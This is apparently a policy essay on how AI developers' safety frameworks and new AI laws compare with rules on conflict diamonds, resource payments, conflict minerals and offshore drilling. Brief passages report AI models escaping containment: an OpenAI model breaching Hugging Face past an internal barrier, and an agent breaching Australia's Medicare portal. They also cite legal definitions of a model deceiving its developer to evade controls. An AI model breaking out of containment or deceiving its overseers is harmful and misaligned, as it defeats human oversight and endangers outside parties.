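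Oil companies have made the same kind of argument. The American Petroleum Institute opposed compulsory disclosure of payments, arguing that it would make American companies less competitive. People who make this argument usually benefit if it is accepted, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and report more, which they thought was the best choice. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also accept the company's point that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had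 crossed a threshold.

Williams and Freund still have many worries. A pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was real, and might have pushed governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying the model's release anyway would not have that effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might weaken theirs too without adopting the new reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could easily have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it released very capable models. They also think that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be lobbying harder for it.

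They also say, correctly, that the old pledge was always conditional, but the condition is now reversed. Before, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. The two versions might often lead to the same decision if Anthropic had full information about every competitor, but it rarely does. When it doesn't know what a rival is doing, the new version doesn't require it to add the safeguards that the old one required it to keep.

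Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would change his mind when he heard the Sirens. Critics object to the change precisely because it avoids this kind of constraint.

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped pledge. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, as did some people who want AI to advance faster. The signers agreed that the company's conduct did not match its reputation,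 even though they held different views on how fast AI should go.

Twelve days later, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

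The company paused nine months after giving up its general promise to pause. Outsiders had no way to predict this and have no text to hold the company to if the pause ends too early. Its defenders can fairly say that conduct matters more than wording. The rise in the share price also suggests that a short pause costs less than the collective-action argument implies, though investors may simply have thought six weeks too short to matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants the speed limits written into law.

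### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the pledge, and it ties Anthropic's promises to what the company knows about its competitors. The table lists the appendix's three situations and a fourth that the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
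| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or nobody knows how good they are | No promise to delay |

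Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, two with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. The promise to match does not apply because it requires strong evidence about every rival, and the first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not far enough ahead. One careless company has therefore released Anthropic from both promises, much like a veto in the Kimberley Process, except that Anthropic can still choose to be careful.

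The appendix covers "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met this threshold, so the appendix now applies. Anthropic itself must judge whether any competitor is close behind and how safe that competitor's models are, though it admits that it will often lack the information. It must publish a comparison with rivals only if it finds the industry's overall risk high and relies on the comparison to justify going ahead. The strongest check in the arrangement is that the board and the trust must both approve if the comparison plays a major part in the decision.

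Other companies have similar exits. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser. It describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It sets no trigger comparable to OpenAI's and no minimum level of protection. Both frameworks came out within six months of Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024, so the idea may have spread from one company to the next.

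OpenAI's conditions are the best of these, but the minimum they set depends on competitors' safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound only for some dangers. A person who wants help with a poison will go to whichever model gives it, so a strict company prevents little while a lax rival offers the same help. But if the danger is a model breaking out of its developer's systems, each badly contained model adds to the danger. One of OpenAI's models got past an internal barrier and breached Hugging Face, and a rival's poor containment gives OpenAI no reason to relax its own. None of the clauses makes this distinction, although OpenAI's test of overall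 risk leaves room for it.

### What would make a rewrite harder

Requiring advance notice is the simplest safeguard. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a change and apply it on the same day. A notice period of a few months would give staff, customers and legislators time to object while the old promise still applied. It would also delay urgent improvements, unless it applied only to changes that loosen the rules.

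Redlines mark every change from the previous text, so readers don't have to compare long documents themselves. Anthropic published them for version 2.2 and for each version from 3.1 to 3.4, but its list shows none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every line, so the company explained its reasons in a post instead. A short list of the promises it had dropped would have been more useful than either a redline or the post.

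Anthropic does this better for its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target dates of old goals, so a reader can compare them with the results. One goal was to build a system for finding ways around the company's own safeguards by January 2027, and Anthropic recorded finishing it in October 2026. The company also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has missed them, though nothing stops it from doing so.

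Requiring a board vote makes it slightly harder for a company to rewrite its promises. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy but need only consult the trust. The policy gives the trust a veto when the company relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify a risk, but the board could remove that veto without the trust's approval.

Requiring outside consent for changes would be a much higher barrier. The Kimberley consensus rule is one example, but it has also prevented improvements to the definition of conflict diamonds. An AI company could avoid that problem by requiring consent only for changes that weaken a promise, but someone would then have to decide which changes those are. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause but also created the Risk Reports, and Williams and Freund, who had no stake in defending it, approved of it only after a second look.

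## What changed when extractive rules had law behind them

An AI company can edit its own safety policy, but it has to persuade legislators to change a law or a court to strike one down. Oil companies have done both. Since 2002, governments have given legal force to rules on diamonds, payments, minerals and offshore drilling, and economists have tried to measure the effects of some of those laws.

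### How a diamond certificate became customs law

The Kimberley text only says what each member "should" do. The US Congress's *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) turned that advice into a ban with criminal penalties. The act orders the president to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond that has not gone through the scheme. Importers and exporters must keep full records, and customs officers can seize a parcel like any other illegal import. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $50,000 and, for an individual, up to ten years in prison. Company officers who wilfully take part face the same punishment.

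The act defines the problem more broadly than Kimberley does. Its opening findings say that "rebels and state actors" were using diamond money to pay for military activities and atrocities. But the ban depends on the certificate, so if a member government certifies diamonds that its own army controls, they can enter the United States lawfully unless another law, such as sanctions, keeps them out.

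The ban also depends on trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally stop a member from accepting a product from some members and refusing it from others, so the governments behind Kimberley needed a waiver. The American act, and so its ban, has force only while the president certifies that such a waiver, or a suitable decision of the UN Security Council, is in effect.

The regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in December 2002 lets each member state set its own penalties, but they must be heavy enough that an offender can't profit from the offence. It also forbids anyone to knowingly help get round the rules. Officials may release a detained parcel if the mistake was innocent and the importer corrects it.

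The EU regulation also gave officials power over the diamond trade's own voluntary system. A dealers' organisation can apply for a place on an official list. Its members must then guarantee on every invoice that the stones are not conflict diamonds, refuse stones from suspect sources, keep their invoices for three years and have an independent auditor check them. The organisation must expel serious offenders and publicise the expulsion. In exchange, officials may accept a member's signed declaration as proof that stones for export entered the EU lawfully, while other exporters have to produce the evidence.

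The regulation defined conflict diamonds in law, which removed the diamond exchanges' old reason for not expelling dealers, the risk of a lawsuit. It also gave the exchanges a reason to act, since an organisation that breaks its undertakings can be taken off the list and its members can lose their easier paperwork. Joining the list is still voluntary, but officials now control the benefit of joining.

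Enforcement fell short of the statutes, at least in America. The 2003 act required the GAO, Congress's audit office, to report on how well the act worked, and the GAO's *Conflict Diamonds* (2006) found large gaps. The United States doesn't mine rough diamonds commercially, so over time it should not export more than it imports, except from stockpiles. Yet recorded exports exceeded imports by almost 3 million carats in 2003. Better record-keeping had cut the excess to under 300,000 carats by 2005, but the government could not explain the rest. Customs officers did not regularly open parcels to compare the stones with the certificate. In 2004 and 2005 the United States failed to confirm receipt of most shipments from Canada, Belgium, Israel and the United Kingdom. Seventeen private firms issued the American certificates under licence, and the government had not yet implemented a plan to check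 them.

Unlike most Kimberley review teams, Congress's auditors published their findings, and they addressed recommendations to the agencies responsible.

### Whether the diamond rules reduced fighting

Mitchell, the former Kimberley auditor, argued that the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended before the scheme could affect them. The best attempt to test the scheme's effect on war is *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, by the economists Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024). They compared parts of Africa where people could probably dig for river diamonds with parts where they could not.

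They used geology rather than a map of actual mines, which would have misled them because fighting can open or close a mine and nobody counts small diggings reliably. Rivers carry diamonds away from the volcanic rock that contains them and drop them downstream, where anyone with a shovel can look for them. Rigterink had earlier located suitable rock in very old parts of the earth's crust, found the rivers running within 750 metres of it and followed them downstream for up to 600 kilometres.

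Binzel and colleagues divided the continent into 10,128 squares about 55 kilometres across. Of these, 689 contained a stretch of river likely to hold diamonds. They used a public database of conflict events to record whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013. The table shows the average share of squares with a battle in a given year.

| Squares | 1997–2000 | 2002–05 | 2006–09 | 2010–13 |
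|---|---|---|---|---|
| With likely diamond rivers | 8.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Without | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

Battles in the diamond squares fell by 4.8 percentage points between the first two periods, and battles elsewhere fell by 0.5. The difference, 4.3 points, is a rough estimate of the scheme's effect. The economists' own calculation treats the chance of a battle as a sum of three parts:

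chance of a battle = the square's usual level + that year's level across Africa + an extra amount for diamond squares in that period

The estimate of this extra amount was −5.5 points for 2002 to 2005, −6.5 for the next four years and −7.2 for the last four. It is larger than the rough figure because the economists compared every period with 2001 alone, when the diamond squares were slightly further above the others than their earlier average.

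They then repeated the calculation in several ways to check whether something other than the certificates could explain the fall. The figures below are in percentage points, again measured against 2001.

| Version | 1997–2000 | 2002–05 | 2006–09 | 2010–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.1 | −5.5 | −6.5 | −7.2 |
| Leaving out Angola and Sierra Leone | −1.8 | −2.8 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Leaving out squares with diamonds in the host rock | −0.6 | −4.4 | −5.4 | −6.0 |
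| Allowing for weather and geography | −1.7 | −4.9 | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| Also comparing only within the same country and year | −1.8 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 |
| Using a different conflict database | −1.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −7.0 |

The third version accounts for other reforms of the time by removing the industrial squares. From about 2001 big mining companies came under new pressure to report on their conduct, and from 2004 the United States enforced its foreign bribery law more strictly. Those measures affected industrial mines, which dig into the host rock, rather than people sifting gravel by a river. Removing the industrial squares changed the results little.

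Gold provides another test because people also dig for it by hand in rivers all over Africa and armed groups profit from it, but no Kimberley certificate covers it. If rebels had simply become weaker wherever people dig by hand, gold areas should have become calmer too. The 4,405 squares suitable for gold did not become calmer before or after the scheme began. Conflict did not increase there either, so there is no sign that large numbers of fighters moved from diamonds to gold. But the data end in 2013, so they miss most of the later switch to gold in the Central African Republic.

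Fighting fell in every version, but the size of the fall varies and depends heavily on the use of 2001 as the baseline. In the version without Angola and Sierra Leone, the fall in 2002 to 2005 was 2.8 points measured against 2001, but only 1.0 point (2.8 minus 1.8) measured against the average of 1997 to 2000. In the version that compares squares within the same country, the fall shrinks similarly, to 2.7 points in the first period and 1.1 in the last. The gaps between 1997–2000 and 2001 are not statistically significant, which is why Binzel and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of square were on similar paths beforehand. Still, 2001 may have been an unusually violent year along the diamond rivers, and some of the later fall could be a return to normal.

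The end of the wars is harder to control for. Comparing squares within one country removes the effect of a peace that calms the whole country equally. But if armies were fighting over diamond fields, violence will fall more there than elsewhere when the war stops, whatever stopped it. Angolan soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, and a ceasefire followed within weeks. The Kimberley scheme did not come into force until January 2003, yet the estimated effect for 2002 is already 4.2 points. The economists count 2002 as the first year because members able to issue certificates agreed that March to start at once. That is reasonable, though few dealers could have felt the effect so soon. Outside Angola and Sierra Leone, the yearly figures become statistically significant only in 2004, which fits a trade ban that needed time to work.

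The main measure also leaves out most of the violence that campaigners complain about. The database defines a battle as a clash between two organised armed groups, which excludes the 2008 shootings at Marange, where Zimbabwean soldiers fired on unarmed diggers. The second database includes large-scale killing of civilians, but only in conflicts that caused at least 25 deaths in a year, and it doesn't separate those killings from the other violence it records.

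Other researchers have reached different conclusions. According to Binzel and colleagues, Heffernan compared whole countries in 2016 and found that the scheme had reduced conflict, while Berman and colleagues found no substantial effect in 2017. The second study concentrated on industrial mines, so it offers little evidence about river diamonds. Trade figures offer some support for the scheme, though they don't record smuggled stones. *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2022) found that member countries trade more rough diamonds with each other, and that the scheme reduces trade from countries at war.

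Binzel and colleagues first circulated their study as a discussion paper in 2023, and the economics index IDEAS lists no journal version. On the evidence so far, the Kimberley scheme probably reduced battles along the diamond rivers, but by less than the headline figure. The study can't show how much of that reduction came from the law, because the scheme never ran without it. Every member had to enact customs rules, and the ban on trading with non-members took effect at the same time.

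### Payment reports, by choice and by law

Payments to governments allow a better comparison, because companies could publish them voluntarily for years before any law required it. Healy and Serafeim found in *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* that oil and gas companies very rarely disclosed what they paid host governments, and that the companies and their investors thought disclosure would be costly for them. Most of the benefit of disclosure went to the host country's citizens.

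Campaigners had wanted stock market rules from the start, and in 2010 Congress required one. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the banking crisis, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, to make listed oil, gas and mining companies report their payments to governments. The SEC needed three attempts to write a rule that lasted.

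| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | The SEC adopts the first rule |
| July 2013 | A federal court strikes it down after the American Petroleum Institute sues |
| June 2016 | The SEC adopts a second rule |
| February 2017 | Congress and President Trump cancel it |
| December 2020 | The SEC adopts a third rule |
| September 2024 | The first reports fall due |

The SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers*, the text of a later rule, describes the court's decision. Congress cancelled the second rule under a procedure that also bars an agency from issuing one that is substantially the same. But Congress did not repeal section 1504, so the SEC still had to write a rule. *Stag Hunt* (Nissen, 2021) discusses the third rule, which took effect in March 2021.

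The third rule requires less detail than the 2016 version, under which a company would have reported roughly contract by contract. A company can now combine similar projects in the same region, so two gold mines of the same type in one province may appear as a single figure, which makes a suspiciously low payment from one of them harder to notice. Companies also "furnish" the reports to the regulator instead of filing them. Covington's *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024) explains that this protects them from one kind of liability for false statements, though the general law against fraud still applies. The duty remained in force after the next change of government, and *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers* (Tucker and Holmes, 2025) gave companies a deadline of 29 September that year.

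The American rule was absent for most of fourteen years, but the idea spread to the European Union and Canada, which passed their own laws. Global Financial Integrity's *Companies in extractive industries report their payments to governments more* gives June 2015 as the date Canada's came into force and November 2015 as the deadline for EU countries. Those laws stayed in place when Washington withdrew its rule in 2017, and *Victims of their own success abroad?* argues that they softened the effect of the withdrawal. A company listed in both New York and London still had to report in London, so a lobby that defeated the American rule could still gain only part of what it wanted.

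### What Rauter found

European and Canadian companies had to report their payments while many of their competitors did not, and the rules took effect at different times in different countries between 2014 and 2017. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, used these differences to measure the laws' effects. Because the company reports did not exist before the laws, Rauter took payment figures from the reports that host countries publish under the EITI, which cover years before and after.

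Companies that had to report increased their payments to governments by about 12% relative to companies that did not. The host countries were already publishing payments under the EITI, so this increase came on top of whatever the voluntary initiative had achieved. The EITI figures that Rauter used gave one total per company and country, while the new reports broke payments down by project and type. Companies also had to publish these reports on their own websites.

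The laws appear to have worked mainly through embarrassment. The effect was stronger for companies that campaigners had already shamed or that received a lot of press coverage, for subsidiaries in corrupt countries, and for companies whose payments depended heavily on an official's discretion. So damage to reputation, the main penalty available to most voluntary regimes, affects companies once a law forces every company it covers to publish figures outsiders can compare.

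The laws also reduced new investment by the reporting companies, which fell by 28% relative to their competitors. In Africa, where Rauter could see the results of licence auctions, the reporting companies made fewer bids and won fewer licences. Some of those licences went instead to companies outside the laws, which were less productive. After a licence moved to a company that did not have to report, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points relative to licences that moved to one that did. Investors seem to have expected the laws to hurt the reporting companies, which lost about 2.8% of their market value, or some $1.6 billion for the average firm, around the events that made the laws more likely.

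Host countries therefore gained revenue from existing projects and lost some efficiency on new ones. Rauter does not give a single figure for the net result, and attributes the loss to the laws' uneven coverage rather than to disclosure itself. That is plausible, since the licences went to companies outside the rules, but nobody has yet observed what happens when every company has to report. The 2014 collapse in oil prices may also have affected the results, because the comparison removes that shock only if it hit both groups of companies about equally.

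A law can change what a company lobbies for. In February 2020 Total, the French oil company, wrote to the American regulator that differences in reporting rules put European companies at a disadvantage, and that an American requirement "should restore a level playing field". Companies tend to argue before a law binds them that it would help their competitors, but once they are bound by it, the same argument gives them a reason to want their competitors covered too.

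### Conflict minerals

Section 1502, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, shows how a well-meant disclosure law can go wrong. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which helped fund armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies listed in America must find out whether these metals in their products came from Congo or its neighbours and, if so, report on how they checked their suppliers.

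Although the law doesn't ban the minerals, a manufacturer that can't tell which mine its tin came from can avoid having to find out by buying none from the region, and from 2011 many buyers did. Congo's president had also suspended mining in the east for six months from September 2010. Hundreds of thousands of miners with no connection to the militias lost customers.

Researchers disagree about how the law affected violence, as a summary by Binzel and colleagues shows. Baik and colleagues found that conflict declined in the regions covered by the law after 2014, when the first company reports came out. Four other studies found either no overall effect, with violence moving elsewhere, or an increase. One of the four, by Parker and Vadheim, found that looting of civilians increased and that battles moved towards gold-mining areas that the rules did not yet reach. A militia that can tax a working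 mine has some reason to keep the miners alive, and it may rob villages instead when the mine closes.

The studies may partly disagree because they cover different periods. One that starts in 2010 includes the mining suspension and the sudden loss of buyers, while one that starts in 2014 mostly measures the law's effects after companies and mines had begun to adapt. If so, the order in which restrictions and certification arrive matters. Under the Kimberley rules, a digger in a member country could keep selling legally as long as the government issued certificates, because members built the certificate system and the ban together. Most Congolese miners had no comparable certificate when the buyers left. Diggers in the Central African Republic were in the same position after the 2013 suspension.

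Section 1502 is also under political attack. In June 2026 two Republicans who lead the House Financial Services Committee, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, asked President Trump to let the regulator waive or revise the requirement, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). They said the rule was ineffective, had caused unintended humanitarian harm and had helped China gain influence over Central African minerals. Some research supports the claim of humanitarian harm. The law allows a waiver if the president decides that national security requires one, so statutes, like voluntary commitments, can include a way to set their requirements aside.

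### Offshore drilling before and after the Deepwater Horizon

Diamond and payment laws mostly govern trade and paperwork. Offshore drilling is closer to AI safety, because its rules are meant to prevent rare disasters and each company writes its own plan for doing so. A drilling company's safety management programme does much the same job as an AI company's frontier safety framework. The programme sets out how the company will look for hazards, control changes to equipment and procedures, train staff and investigate accidents.

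In 1991 the American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, considered making such programmes compulsory. The industry asked to adopt them voluntarily instead. The American Petroleum Institute, which also writes the industry's technical standards, published a recommended programme in 1993, and the regulator agreed to wait and see how many companies took it up. Most large operators did, but adoption was less consistent among smaller ones, and no outsider had to check whether companies followed the programmes they had adopted.

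The regulator waited sixteen years before proposing, in 2009, to make four parts of the programme compulsory. BP opposed the detailed rules in its reply that September, writing that the voluntary programmes had been very successful. Seven months later, on 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

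A national commission appointed by President Obama concluded in January 2011 that the Petroleum Institute could not be relied on to set safety standards while it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. The institute's standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could already meet. The regulator had copied many of them into its own rules, so the law had the same weakness. The commission also blamed the government for making one agency responsible for both policing offshore drilling and collecting revenue from it. It wanted the industry to set up a safety institute like the one American nuclear operators have, to supplement government oversight.

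In October 2010, before the report came out, the government made the whole programme compulsory and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required accredited outsiders to lead the audits, which companies could previously do with their own staff. Each company still writes its own plan, but it must now have one and follow it, and can be fined or ordered to stop work if it does not.

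It is hard to tell how much safer the rule has made drilling. There has been no American blowout on that scale since 2010, but this is only modest evidence that the rule worked. If such a disaster would happen once every twenty years on average without the rule, the chance of sixteen years without one would be about 45% if the rule did nothing and about 67% if it halved the risk. The government also reorganised the regulator and tightened the rules on wells and blowout equipment in the same period, so even a clear improvement would have several possible causes.

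Because the statistics are missing, the evidence has to come from expert reviews. In 2012 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned the regulator not to reduce the programmes to a checklist, because a company can have every document in order and still run a dangerous rig. In 2023 another Academies committee judged that companies and regulators had become considerably better since the blowout at managing the risk of a major accident, but that progress was uneven and critical gaps remained.

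## Which AI safety promises now have law behind them

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made safety frameworks compulsory for large AI developers, much as the US government did with drilling companies' safety programmes after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework, but still decides most of what it contains. According to the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature acted because the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported enough.

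Two other states have followed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law also takes effect in January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

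The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice that spells out those duties. The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

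| Promise | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Code signatories send theirs to the Commission |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | The Act's own duties apply whatever the framework contains |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Admit outside auditors | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Outside testing under the Code, with exceptions |
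| Protect model weights | To the company's own standard | Same as California | Same as California | To an "adequate" standard |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Only if its framework requires it | Same as California | Same as California | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

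### Who has to comply

A company falls under California's law if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts too, so a developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to refine it is covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The duty to have a framework applies only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and has no minimum revenue.

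Smaller developers above California's computing threshold must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each model, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But the act's fines apply only to large developers, so a small company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

These legal requirements don't depend on whether a company signed a pledge, so Seoul signatories and non-signatories can no longer choose to publish nothing.

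### Publishing a framework and following it

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. Before or when it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

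This rule would have changed the two best-known cases of late reporting. A large developer that released a model with no safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break California law. Google called its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but the act exempts a release only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that its release qualified, but it would have to persuade the state's attorney general or a court.

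Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and first has to learn of the breach. The act therefore protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. A company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation, and must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. The OpenAI team leaders who resigned in 2024 over broken promises could only embarrass the company, but a safety employee can now take evidence to an official who can sue.

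The act's weak part is its fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. If following its own framework forced a company to delay a model by a month, and each day of delay cost $10 million, the delay would cost $300 million. The maximum fine would cost the company as much as 2.4 hours of delay. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so one release could perhaps produce several, but the fines would exceed the cost of the delay only after more than 300 violations. A court finding would also harm the company in ways the fine does not, especially if it were selling shares.

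The first version of New York's RAISE Act set fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for later violations, but amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it rises with a company's size. A company with turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million instead.

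### Whether a company may weaken its framework

California's law lets a company weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, nobody has to approve it, and the attorney general can't restore the old text.

The 30 days allowed for publishing also appear to run from the change, so under the statute a company could change its rules, release a model under the new ones and tell the public three weeks later. It's unclear which version the company would have to follow during those three weeks. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

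The act does set some limits. A framework has to cover all ten subjects, so a company can't delete the part on thresholds, though it can raise them. A document with no real procedures would probably not count as a framework. The act also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore break this rule by relaxing its safeguards while assuring the public that nothing had changed.

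New York and Illinois do no more to prevent companies from rewriting their frameworks. New York requires companies to update the framework every year, or sooner after a material modification (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois also requires a yearly update. However, New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which it might use to demand more.

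These laws raise the expected penalty for cheating on a safety policy and stop companies from dropping one silently, but they do little to deter companies from rewriting one. They may even encourage rewriting. Before 2026, a company that missed a deadline in its policy risked criticism. Now the same lapse can be illegal, which gives the company a reason to remove the deadline beforehand or never write it down.

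A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the statutory document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped the policy's general pledge to pause. Even if the policy had been the statutory framework, Anthropic could have made the same change by publishing its reasons, which it did.

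European law, by contrast, sets the standard itself, so a company that rewrites its safety framework keeps the same legal duties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from attack. Under the Code, signatories must send the Commission their frameworks, and any updates, within five business days. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

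The company still sets its own criteria, so if it weakened them, the Commission would have to show that they no longer met the Act. That could be hard because there is no agreed way to measure most of these risks. But the Commission can ask for the evidence and test the model itself, while California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

The Code remains optional. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. Companies that refuse are still bound by the Act and have to prove compliance some other way, much as an Antwerp dealer outside the EU's list of approved diamond organisations has to give customs more evidence.

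### Reporting incidents

Deadlines for incident reports are the clearest improvement on the pledges. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the Illinois law, developers report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

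The narrow definition of an incident limits what these deadlines achieve. In California a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
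- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Even if someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the duty to report would not apply until somebody was hurt. By then a report could do little to limit the damage. The part of the act that protects employees uses a wider definition, which also covers theft that damages property.

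The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably falls outside California's definition too. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Even a prompt report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to American officials but has no duty to warn a foreign government.

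The EU's Code covers more. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, and between two and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. The reports go to European authorities, so the Australian government could still learn of an incident late.

The public will learn little from individual reports in California, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names. Secrecy makes sense for a weakness that others could exploit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a company's reports against other sources, as Nigeria's administrator did to find unreported royalties.

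### Outside auditors

The California and New York laws require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and, for each new model, how much those assessors were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The statute also has rules on what auditors may see, how long companies keep records and what they must publish. Until the audit requirement starts in 2028, no American law requires companies to hire the auditors they promised under the White House Accord.

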